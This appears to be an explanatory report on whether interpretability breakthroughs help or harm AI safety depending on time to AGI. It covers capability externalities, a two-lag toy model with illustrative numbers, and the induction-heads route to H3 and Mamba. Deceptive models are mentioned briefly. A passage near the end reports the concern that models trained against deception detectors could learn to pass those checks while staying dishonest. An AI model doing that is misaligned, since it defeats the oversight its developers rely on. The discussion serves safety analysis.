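# How the time left until AGI changes whether an interpretability advance helps or harms safety

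## What the question asks

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A modern model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers design a training process that automatically adjusts these numbers until the network performs well, so they can build a working system without knowing much about how it works. Interpretability researchers look at the values that flow through the network as it runs (its activations) and try to work out what they represent. Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious branch, aims to recover the algorithms that the network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) splits that job into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

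Deception is a major reason safety researchers care about interpretability. Training could produce a system that misleads its operators, and Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the opacity of models makes such a tendency hard to detect. But understanding a model also helps people improve it. A finding that lets one team detect deception might let another build a cheaper or stronger model, and so bring forward AGI, which here means an AI system that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Whether the safety benefit is worth AGI arriving sooner may depend on how far away AGI was to begin with, and people who have considered this disagree about whether having less time makes such a finding more helpful or more harmful.

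### A full solution to superposition

Suppose a researcher finds a full solution to superposition. Should she be glad?

In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. (Neurons are the network's basic units, and each one outputs a single number.) Early researchers tried to read networks one neuron at a time. Sharkey and colleagues recount that these researchers found that a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing, so neurons can't simply be labeled with one concept each.

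A toy case shows how overlapping can work. Take two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C. The outputs of the two neurons fix a point on a flat plane, and the network gives each concept its own direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To check for A, a later part of the network measures how far the point lies along A's direction. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5 each. Discarding the negative readings, a routine operation in neural networks, leaves the right answer. But if A and B are both present at that strength, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. Overlapping therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, as is true of most concepts. A paragraph about chess, for example, rarely mentions kidney disease. A layer of a real network has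 thousands of neurons and room for a vast number of nearly separate directions, and researchers don't know in advance which directions the network uses.

The best-known tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which tries to separate a network's overlapping concepts into individual readable features. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of directions from a long list. Write x for the activations, dᵢ for the directions on the list and fᵢ for how strongly each one is present. In the basic version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

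‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at which texts activate it. The method gives partial results, and Sharkey and colleagues list the weak theoretical basis of such decomposition methods among the field's open problems. A full solution would be a complete and correct inventory of the concepts in any model.

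The debate also refers repeatedly to probes and induction heads. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. To build one for deception, they collect activations from honest and dishonest answers, train the classifier to tell them apart, and run it on new answers. Unlike with a sparse autoencoder, researchers must decide beforehand what to look for, and the probe may instead respond to something that merely correlates with dishonesty. An induction head is a mechanism inside transformers, the network design behind today's language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head supplies "Lovelace".

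*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan posted in April 2023, considers almost exactly the discoverer's case. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend them to.) They wrote that a breakthrough on superposition could greatly improve our understanding of what language models compute, but could also lead to more efficient designs that cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They thought a model built on better understanding might at least be easier to understand, but they gave this little weight because other engineers would soon modify the design by trial and error and make it harder to understand again.

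The tenfold saving would be a capability externality, an unintended contribution of safety research to making AI systems more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this side effect probably grows in proportion to how useful the research is for alignment. If they are right, the fact that small interpretability results have been harmless is only weak evidence that a large one would be. They also argued that most findings have little impact and a few have a great deal, so five harmless publications do not show that the sixth will be harmless.

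### Protective and dangerous technologies

The usual standard for judging such cases is differential technological development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his definition in full, which begins with "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". Bostrom doubted that anyone could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so that defences are in place before the weapons spread.

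The principle is awkward to apply because it can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but also leaves it with less to fear from striking first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it might help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now, and he advises regularly re-evaluating what counts as protective. Interpretability is harder to classify than the shield because a single published result can be both protective and dangerous. Bostrom's attention to order still helps, because it leads the discoverer to ask whether the protective or the dangerous use will come first.

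### How the dispute arose

Alignment researchers had argued about capability externalities for some time before anyone had a good example. Some held that transparency research had contributed almost nothing to capabilities. Others replied that progress on the two is hard to separate in deep learning, since tools for finding faults also help improve a product.

In December 2022, "Hungry Hungry Hippos", known as H3, proposed a language-model design for handling longer texts, drawing on earlier work by Anthropic researchers on induction heads. Safety researchers on Twitter worried that interpretability research had led to a capability advance, and Chan later recalled that their concern was one of the reasons for the April 2023 post. Anthropic was already cautious about what it published. Olah, who led its interpretability work, wrote that there was no research area in which the company treated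 everything as safe to publish.

Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer, and the several colleagues whose opinions they printed disagreed widely. Neel Nanda called a better understanding of superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and "well worth the capabilities externalities". Lucius Bushnaq thought that interpretability had done so little for capabilities only because it was still so bad. He estimated that proper alignment requires enough understanding to write a language model by hand, without training, that is roughly as good as GPT-2 (a model that OpenAI released in 2019). He expected understanding that deep to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Stephen Casper suspected that mechanistic interpretability might not matter much either way, "especially on short timelines".

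The argument spread over the following months. NicholasKross (2023) published an essay in May titled *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*. In August, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* questioned the safety benefits. It pointed out that behavioural tests had already shown that models suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences during training, and that interpretability added only the fact that induction heads appear at the same time. If that criticism holds generally, interpretability advances do less for safety than hoped, however much time is left until AGI.

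### Two opposed claims about timing

The first claim is that capability-enabling results are more dangerous when AGI is near. If AGI is two years away and a result brings it three months closer, safety researchers lose an eighth of their remaining time. If AGI is thirty years away, the same three months are a small loss, and a safety tool has decades to develop from a laboratory finding into something engineers rely on. Bushnaq supplied one premise of this view when he urged researchers to set up norms of secrecy early, so that the task would not take up time "near the end, when time is even more precious". Whether late months are worth more depends partly on serial time, the calendar time that work takes because its steps must be done in order, however many people help.

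The second claim comes from a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post about the Hungry Hungry Hippos paper. The commenter expected a solution to superposition to do more harm than good overall, but to bring many alignment benefits in the short term. The solution would therefore be net-negative if AGI is further off, and "the closer AGI is to now, the more positive a superposition solution becomes". The commenter did not explain the mechanism, but the natural reading is that safety researchers could use the inventory of concepts almost at once, while engineers would need years to turn it into better architectures, and an early AGI would arrive before the engineers had finished.

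That reading is hard to reconcile with another comment by the same person further down the thread. They disliked current mechanistic interpretability because they expected large capability improvements "before and at the same time as the alignment improvements", which is nearly the reverse order. The two remarks can both be true if superposition is a special case, but the commenter gave no reason to think it is.

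They had a separate reason for their wider pessimism, which was that alignment is harder than capability work and fewer people do it, so a finding that could serve either purpose will mostly serve capabilities. Another participant replied that this doesn't clearly follow, because one more way to make progress may add nothing to a field that already has many easy ones but greatly help a field that has hardly any.

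The two claims conflict over results that help both safety and capabilities, as a solution to superposition would. The time to AGI, or T, is the number of months from a result's publication to the date AGI would have arrived without that result. The safety lag is the time between a result and its first real use in making AI systems safer, and the capability lag is the time between a result and its first real use in making frontier systems more capable. Once in use, the result raises the pace of safety work by a fraction s and the pace of capability work by a fraction g. Its net effect is the safety progress completed by the time AGI arrives if the result appears, minus the safety progress completed by the time AGI arrives if it doesn't. People who hold the first claim think the safety lag is long. The commenter thought it was short, at least for superposition, and shorter than the capability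 lag.

### How far away AGI is

Nobody knows T, and forecasts of AGI vary widely, partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI is a single system that passes a short list of language, mathematics and video-game tests. The other question also requires skill with a robot body. The philosopher Toby Ord forecasts a different event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. In July 2026 his median date for it was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from roughly three years away to more than a hundred. He thought arrival within nine months was less likely but could not rule it out. The research organisation METR tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, which has been growing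 steeply. If that growth continues, it favours an early date, but estimating the date also requires judging how long a task an AGI would have to manage, and no one has a well-tested answer.

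## Calculating the net effect when the AGI date is known and when it is uncertain

Attempts to quantify this trade-off go back at least to 2015, when Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, asked how much AGI research a safety project can produce as a by-product and still be beneficial. They assumed that the world needs a fixed amount of research to build AGI and a larger fixed amount to make it safe. If 200 units of AGI research and 2,000 units of safety research remain, safety research has to advance more than ten times as fast as AGI research to finish first. They therefore counted a project as beneficial only if it produced more than ten units of safety research for each unit of AGI research. In their example, a rat simulation that produced six units failed this test and a mathematics paper that produced eleven passed.

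This test gets harder to pass as AGI approaches. If only 20 units of AGI research remain and safety research has not progressed, a project needs a ratio of 100. That fits the claim that capability-enabling results are more dangerous when AGI is near. But the test treats all of a project's effects as immediate, so it can't represent delayed harm. The commenter who made the opposite claim in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* expected a superposition solution to help alignment in the short term and do its harm later.

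### A model with two delays

The model below is this report's own illustration. It uses made-up numbers, not estimates, to show how the effects interact.

Ordinary safety work yields c points of progress a month, where a point is an arbitrary unit. Ordinary capability work also moves at a steady pace and would reach AGI in T months. Today someone publishes an interpretability result. After the safety lag, Ls, safety researchers start using it and work faster by a fraction s from then on, making c(1 + s) points a month. After the capability lag, Lc, developers of frontier systems start using it and work faster by a fraction g from then on.

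If T is no longer than Lc, AGI arrives before developers have used the result, and the date doesn't move. If T is longer, then T − Lc months' worth of ordinary capability work remains when developers start using the result. At the faster pace they finish it in (T − Lc)/(1 + g) months. AGI therefore comes forward by d months, where

d = (T − Lc) − (T − Lc)/(1 + g) = (T − Lc) · g/(1 + g)

For example, if 24 months of work remain and developers become 20% faster, they finish in 20 months and AGI comes 4 months early.

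Safety researchers now have T − d months instead of T, which costs them c·d points of ordinary progress. In return they gain an extra c·s points in every month between the safety lag and the arrival of AGI. So

Net effect = c·s·max(0, T − d − Ls) − c·d

The "max" sets the gain to zero if AGI arrives before safety researchers have used the result.

This measure is less strict than the 2015 test. The rat simulation brings AGI closer by one unit of AGI research and adds six units of safety research. If the world was producing fewer than six units of safety research for every unit of AGI research, more safety research will exist when AGI arrives than without the simulation, so the net effect is positive. Gooen and Shovelain reject the project because they assume that AGI will be unsafe unless researchers finish all 2,000 units first. The model here assumes that every point of safety progress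 has value. If partial progress were worthless, a positive net effect would matter only where it allowed researchers to finish all the safety work before AGI arrived.

The constant c is also a simplification. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, wrote that alignment work might slow down as researchers use up the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field and the models they experiment on come to resemble the first AGI more closely. He guessed that these factors combine into roughly linear progress, with each year of work removing about one percentage point from a risk that he put at 50% in 2022, but he called these numbers very uncertain. He also argued that the average rate would be linear even if progress itself were not, but an average over fifty years doesn't show whether the particular months that a result takes away would have been productive.

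The formula for d also complicates the earlier example of a result that brings AGI three months closer. With a capability lag of one year, developers have 29 years in which to benefit if AGI is thirty years away, and a speed-up of less than 1% saves them three months. If AGI is two years away, they have only one year, and saving three months requires a speed-up of a third. Assuming a three-month loss in both cases therefore compares a trivial result with an extraordinary one. The same result removes fewer months when AGI is near, although each month is a larger share of the time left.

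### What decides the sign

Suppose safety researchers can use a result before developers can, and AGI arrives between those two moments. Then d is zero and the net effect is c·s·(T − Ls). This is positive however large g is, because developers never get to use the result. Now suppose developers can use it first, and AGI again arrives in between. The gain is zero and the net effect is −c·d, which is negative however large s is. When AGI is near, then, the shorter lag decides the sign. (If AGI arrives before anybody uses the result, the net effect is zero.)

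When AGI is far away, both groups have been using the result for a long time, and what matters is how the net effect changes with each extra month of T. Each extra month brings AGI forward by another g/(1 + g) of a month, which leaves safety researchers 1/(1 + g) of a month in which to benefit from their own speed-up. The change in the net effect is

c·s/(1 + g) − c·g/(1 + g) = c(s − g)/(1 + g)

If s is larger than g, each additional month improves the net effect by the same amount, and when T is long enough, these gains outweigh any head start developers had. If g is larger, the net effect steadily worsens, which eventually outweighs any head start for safety. If the two speed-ups are equal, the net effect stops changing, and the side that started first keeps its advantage however long T is.

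The date of AGI therefore doesn't change the verdict on every result. If safety researchers get to use a result first and also gain the larger speed-up from it, its net effect is never negative. If developers have both advantages, it is never positive. The sign can change only where one group gets the result sooner and the other gets more out of it. In those cases the change comes at

T* = [s(1 + g)·Ls − g(1 + s)·Lc] / (s − g)

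which is the value of T at which the gain and the loss are equal.

### Two mirrored results

Set c at 10 points a month and consider two results that each have one advantage for safety and one for capabilities.

Result A has a safety lag of 12 months and a capability lag of 36 months, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. It resembles what the commenter seems to have expected from a superposition solution. Within a year, safety researchers are searching an inventory of concepts for signs of deception, which makes them 10% faster. Engineers need three years to turn the same inventory into better architectures, which then makes them 20% faster.

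Result B reverses these numbers, with a safety lag of 36 months, a capability lag of 12 months, s = 0.2 and g = 0.1. It might be a tool that shows why a training run is going wrong. Developers would adopt it quickly for a modest gain. Safety researchers would need years to make it trustworthy enough to check a model for hidden goals, but would eventually gain more from it.

Without Result A, AGI would arrive at month 60. Developers start using the result at month 36 and finish the remaining 24 months of work in 20, so AGI arrives at month 56 instead. By then, safety researchers have used the result for 44 months and gained one extra point a month, or 44 points. They lose four months of ordinary work, worth 40 points, so the net effect is +4 points.

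For Result B at the same date, 48 months of work remain when developers start using it, and the 10% speed-up brings AGI forward by 48 × 0.1/1.1, or about 4.4 months. Safety researchers use the result for only 19.6 months before AGI arrives. They gain 39.3 points and lose 43.6, for a net effect of −4.4 (calculated from unrounded figures).

| Months to AGI without the result (T) | A: months AGI comes forward | A: net effect | B: months AGI comes forward | B: net effect |
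|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | +12 | 1.1 | −10.9 |
| 60 | 4 | +4 | 4.4 | −4.4 |
| 120 | 14 | −46 | 9.8 | +50.2 |

Ordinary safety work produces 10 points a month. If AGI is 24 months away, Result A therefore adds slightly more than a month's worth of safety work, but if AGI is 120 months away, it causes a net loss of almost five months' worth.

Result A helps and Result B harms if AGI arrives before T = 64.8 months, and the reverse is true if it arrives later. The two results share a turning point because of how the examples are set up. Swapping s with g and Ls with Lc in the formula for T* changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so T* stays the same. Two real results would normally have different turning points, if they had any.

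So each of the two opposed claims is right about one kind of result. The claim that capability-enabling results are more dangerous when AGI is near fits results like Result B, while the commenter's claim that a superposition solution becomes more positive as AGI gets nearer fits results like Result A. People who make these claims can agree about how the model works and still disagree about which kind of result they are looking at.

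Neither claim holds at every date, even for the kind of result it describes. Result A is most valuable when AGI is 36 months away, at +24 points. If AGI is nearer, safety researchers have less time to use the result, and the benefit shrinks, reaching zero at 12 months. Result B does the most harm when AGI is about 38 months away, at −24 points. If AGI is nearer, developers have less time to benefit, so the harm shrinks too. Neither result would have a net effect if it appeared six months before AGI.

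McKernon and Shovelain (2023) reached part of this conclusion in words in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. Shovelain also worked on the 2015 model. They wrote that the balance between risk and benefit changes over time and differs between projects, and that if extremely powerful AI is coming no matter what, interpretability research becomes more valuable and less dangerous, since people will need to understand the system and the side effects on capabilities may no longer matter. In the model, this is the case in which T is shorter than the capability lag and d is zero. But when AGI is near, a result falls under this case only if developers are slow to use it. Result B still brings AGI forward by about a month when AGI is two years away, without any benefit to safety researchers.

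### Averaging over uncertain dates

The discoverer of a result doesn't know which row of the table she is in. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.40 to AGI being 24 months away, 0.35 to 60 months and 0.25 to 120 months. She should calculate the net effect at each date, multiply it by the probability of that date and add up the answers:

Result A: 0.40 × 12 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × (−46) = −5.3

Result B: 0.40 × (−10.9) + 0.35 × (−4.4) + 0.25 × 50.2 = +6.7

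(The figure for B uses the unrounded values.) On average, then, Result A does harm and Result B does good.

She would have reached the opposite conclusion about both results if she had started from a best guess of the date. The median date is 60 months, where A scores +4 and B scores −4.4. The mean date is 0.40 × 24 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.25 × 120 = 60.6 months, where A scores +3.5 and B scores −3.8. Both dates accurately summarize her beliefs, but using either one would lead her to publish A instead of B.

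The net effect at the mean date differs from the average net effect because the net effect doesn't change linearly with the date. Result A's net effect rises until AGI is three years away and then falls as T grows, so its gain can't exceed 24 points, but its loss has no limit. The ten-year case is the least likely of the three, but its loss is almost four times the gain in the two-year case, which is enough to make the average negative. Result B is the opposite, with a limited loss and an unlimited gain. Calculating the net effect only at 60 months leaves out the ten-year case.

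Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that reducing an uncertain date to a single number is very bad for planning. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will match the best human specialists at nearly any intellectual task. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, so even he leaves a 10% chance that the wait will last more than about a quarter of a century. A planner who heard only the median would prepare for just one part of that range.

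Ord then applies this to his own work. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he thinks there is roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI, his term for the event he forecasts, arrives in that time. A book project therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having those five years.

A book that comes out too late is wasted effort, so uncertainty about the date can reduce its expected value but can't make it negative. The discoverer's case is worse because an interpretability result can do damage if AGI arrives at the wrong time for it. Averaging over dates may then reverse the decision, as it does for both results here, instead of just reducing the expected benefit by a fifth.

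The averages of −5.3 and +6.7 depend heavily on the least likely date, 120 months. If we lower its probability and keep the ratio between the 24-month and 60-month probabilities fixed, Result A's average becomes positive below about 15%, and Result B's becomes negative below about 13.5%. Two people could therefore agree that AGI will most likely arrive within five years and still reach opposite decisions, because one gives the 120-month date a 10% chance and the other gives it 25%. For results like these, whether AGI might be quite far away matters just as much as whether it is very close, which is where arguments about interpretability and timelines tend to concentrate.

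The averages also give a point of safety progress the same value no matter when AGI arrives. Ord advises hedging against an early arrival because the world will be least prepared then. For similar reasons, a point might matter more if AGI comes in two years than if it comes in ten. If points in the two-year case are worth slightly more than twice as much as in the other cases, Result A's average becomes positive. If they are worth more than about two and a half times as much, Result B's average becomes negative. The discoverer has to choose this weighting separately, because a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't determine it.

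### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is that a month of safety work may be worth more at some times than at others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first assumes a constant rate of safety progress, as the model here does, and then drops that assumption. He expects moderate progress until AGI-ready systems exist, followed by a burst lasting weeks to months once researchers can study those systems. Some of that burst would come after AGI arrives but before it is widely deployed, and the net effect as defined here excludes that period. The pace of AI development also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation.

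The model also assumes that a 20% increase in the pace of capability work shortens the remaining time proportionately. It would shorten it by less if other things were already speeding the work up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative calibration, this period lasts 18 months, and available computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. A lab that works more slowly has more computing power at each later stage, so it recovers part of the delay. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research extends the period to only 22.1 months. The same reasoning applies when work gets faster. If a result made capability work 20% faster from the start of this period, the simple formula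 for d would give a saving of three months, while Gan's equation gives about two. The simple formula therefore probably overstates the harm, at least where computing power is growing that quickly.

Competition could change the answer by much more than this. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs cover the period in 18 months, while a shared limit on the computing power they devote to research would stretch it to 69. This 51-month difference is several times larger than any value of d in the table. Gan takes the inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates. Still, the difference suggests that how a result affects who is ahead could matter more than the speed-up itself. A result that one lab keeps secret may give it a lead that its rivals rush to close. In the extreme case where every lab publishes every capability finding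 immediately, Gan finds that labs slow down to the pace they would choose together, because nobody can get ahead.

Whether the effect is to raise or lower risk may itself depend on competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a model in which giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at a critical market size. A discovery that makes training cheaper for everyone is somewhat like giving each firm more resources. In the model with Results A and B, by contrast, an earlier AGI is always a loss.

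The model also represents capability gains as a permanently higher pace, but some gains happen only once. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gives a hypothetical example, a tenfold saving from solving superposition. At the growth rate in Gan's calibration, that saving is equivalent to about 20 months of growth in computing power. On the generous assumption that computing power is all that matters, AGI would come 20 months sooner. If this replaces the 20% speed-up in Result A and everything else stays the same, the net effect with AGI 24 months away is still +12, because engineers haven't started using the result. With AGI 120 months away, safety researchers gain 88 points and lose 200, for a net effect of −112, which is much worse than before.

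But the loss no longer grows as AGI gets further away, while the gain still does. With a one-off gain of this size, the net effect is therefore positive if AGI is less than about three years away, negative if it is between about three and a little over 19 years away (232 months), and positive again beyond that. Neither of the two opposed claims predicts this pattern.

It is hard to know in advance which sort of gain a result will produce. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* separates improvements within the current way of building AI, such as a small change to an existing architecture, from discoveries that start a new one. It also describes a hypothetical interpretability result so useful for performance that many researchers who had regarded interpretability as an academic curiosity take it up. The speed-up from that result would keep growing as more people joined in, so a fixed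 g would understate it. The same post criticizes these debates for squeezing a great deal of complexity into single quantities, and that criticism applies to s and g too. They help show how lags and speed-ups interact, but not what engineers will do with a finding.

Safety benefits can also be temporary. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* warned that if researchers publish powerful tools for detecting deception, organisations may start training their models against those tools. The models could learn to pass the checks while remaining dishonest in ways the checks don't cover. Suppose this happens to Result B, and safety researchers lose their 20% speed-up after three years. They can then gain at most 72 points. With AGI 120 months away they still lose 98 points of ordinary work, so the net effect drops from +50.2 to −26.2. The average over the three dates falls from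 +6.7 to −12.4. Result B then does harm at every date in the table, and it does good only if AGI is between about 5.4 and 7.6 years away.

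## How interpretability results speed up AI capabilities, and how long it takes

The lags and speed-ups of Results A and B were invented. Real values are hard to find because developers rarely explain where their ideas came from, but a few cases are documented well enough for a rough estimate. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* names three ways an interpretability result can lead to a more capable model: by providing a direct insight, by motivating someone else's design, and by speeding up debugging.

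### The three routes

A direct insight comes when researchers change a network to make it easier to understand and the change also makes it perform better. In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. The closest example they could name was SoLU, a change to how neurons compute their output, which made neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Stephen Casper thought that most changes of this kind reduce performance. Forcing a network into separate modules, for example, tends to make it easier to understand but worse at its task.

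The motivation route is less direct. An interpretability paper explains why an existing design works, and someone else uses the explanation to build a new one. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capability papers that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers who wrote them confirmed that it was.

Debugging helps developers get through more experiments. If a developer is training a model to use a particular concept, a tool that reliably shows whether the model has learned it lets her abandon a failed attempt sooner and start the next one. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* doubts that this helps much so far, because capability researchers run experiments too quickly for current interpretability tools to keep up. As a counterexample, it notes that software for visualizing training often saves researchers time.

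*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives an older counterexample. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a network's output back to its causes and used it to find an image classifier that was then the best on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The capability lag can be close to zero when the people who build a tool also use it.

### From induction heads to H3

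The motivation route is the best documented, and its record begins in March 2022, when Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might produce most of a transformer's in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict a text better as it sees more of it. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that this ability improved abruptly just as induction heads formed. When they disabled the induction heads in small models, much of the ability disappeared. They didn't run that experiment on their largest models, so the evidence there was only correlational.

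Later work supports the causal claim for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) predicted made-up sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were disabled. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

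Engineers had a reason to care about this because attention is expensive. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the tokens before it. The number of comparisons grows with n², where n is the length of the text, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid these comparisons by reading the text in order and updating a summary of fixed size:

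xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at step i, xᵢ is the summary and yᵢ is the output. Training sets the values of A, B, C and D. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, can compute all the outputs of such a model together in time that grows with n log n. For a text of n = 65,536 tokens, n² is about 4,000 times as large as n log n (with logarithms to base 2). The real speedup is much smaller because each step takes more computation and current chips suit attention better.

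But state space models were worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two simple tests to find out why. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative-recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". Fu and colleagues chose these tests because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such abilities account for most in-context learning.

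A small attention model got both tests completely right. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the induction-head test, and 86% and 78% on associative recall. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, storing the token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens in different parts of the text. They designed H3 to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

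Q, K and V are three signals computed from the input, ⊙ multiplies two signals element by element, and SSM stands for state space model. In the example, the shift model stores the previous token. When the network reads "2", the first multiplication passes it to the diagonal model because the stored token is "a", and the diagonal model stores the "2". When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the stored "2". H3 scored 100% on the first test and 99.8% on the second.

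One step in this design closely resembles an experiment in the induction-heads paper. A standard transformer needs two layers to form an induction head, because the first layer has to mark each token with the one before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by mixing each token's key (the signal that attention uses to find it) with the key of the preceding token:

new kⱼ = αkⱼ + (1 − α)kⱼ₋₁

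where training sets α between 0 and 1. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, which had shown very little of it before. They made the change to test their explanation and didn't propose it as a better architecture, but H3's shift step does much the same job. Fu and colleagues credit the induction-heads paper for the tests, and they credit linear attention, an older and cheaper approximation of attention, for the general form of the layer.

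### What H3 owes to the finding

State space models already had the saving from n² to n log n, so it doesn't come from interpretability. H3 made these models good enough at language for the saving to be useful. H3's speed doesn't come from interpretability either. A version with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the step-by-step form that state space models share.

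What H3 did improve was the quality of predictions, which researchers measure by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues trained several designs with about 125 million parameters on the same text:

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (an existing state space model) | 24.0 |
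| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 is better than the existing model by three points, a large improvement. But Fu and colleagues scaled up the hybrid with two attention layers, which beat the transformer by 1.0 point. The hybrid built from the existing model had already beaten the transformer by 0.8, so the new layer accounted for about a fifth of the gain in the version that mattered most.

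The tests also had a history outside interpretability. *Zoology* (2023) lists artificial associative-recall tests from 2014, 2016 and 2017, and work on associative memory in neural networks from as early as 1969. Someone could have tried such a test on a state space model without knowing about induction heads. But the induction-heads paper gave researchers a reason to expect this test, out of the many available, to predict how well a model handles real language.

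### Hyena and Mamba

That expectation held up in the next design, Hyena, published in February 2023. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made associative recall harder by using longer sequences and more kinds of token, and found that designs ranked the same on their tests as on ordinary text. Hyena generalizes H3 and needs no attention layers. On sequences of about 131,000 tokens, it answered 97% of the recall questions correctly, while H3 answered less than 1%.

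The gains on real language were smaller. Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less computation at 355 million parameters, but saved almost no computation at around 125 to 150 million. It ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimized version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on texts shorter than about 4,000. Poli and colleagues presented these as promising results for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

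*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023) presented the most influential design in this line of work. The paper used the induction-head test and a second test, selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore irrelevant ones scattered at random between them. Selective copying came from earlier work on recurrent networks (networks that read a text step by step), not from research on induction heads.

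Gu and Dao traced the failures to A, B and C staying the same at every step in earlier state space models, which prevents the model from keeping one token and discarding the next based on their content. In Mamba, how the model updates its summary depends on the current input. Adding this to the H3 architecture raised its score on selective copying from 57% to 99.7%. Gu and Dao also rejected part of Fu and colleagues' explanation of H3, arguing that multiplying signals together couldn't be enough because the multiplication acts on each position separately and can't adjust for varying gaps between relevant tokens.

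The repair itself was an old idea. In the simplest case, Mamba's rule becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where hₜ is the summary, xₜ is the input, and gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If gₜ is 0, the model ignores the current token, and if it is 1, the model replaces the whole summary with it. Recurrent networks had used gates like this for many years. Gu and Dao also note that a 2020 paper, on which both of them had worked, had tried a special case of selection, two years before the induction-heads paper. The main obstacle since then had been speed, which they overcame with an algorithm designed around the memory of modern chips.

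A Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Fu and colleagues had reported that their H3 hybrid beat the transformers available in 2022. When it was compared with Mamba a year later, the 2.7-billion-parameter hybrid averaged 58.0% on a set of language tests, while Mamba averaged 63.3% and Pythia, a newer transformer of about the same size, averaged 59.1%. The hybrid had trained on more text than either.

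### Whether the line reached widely used models

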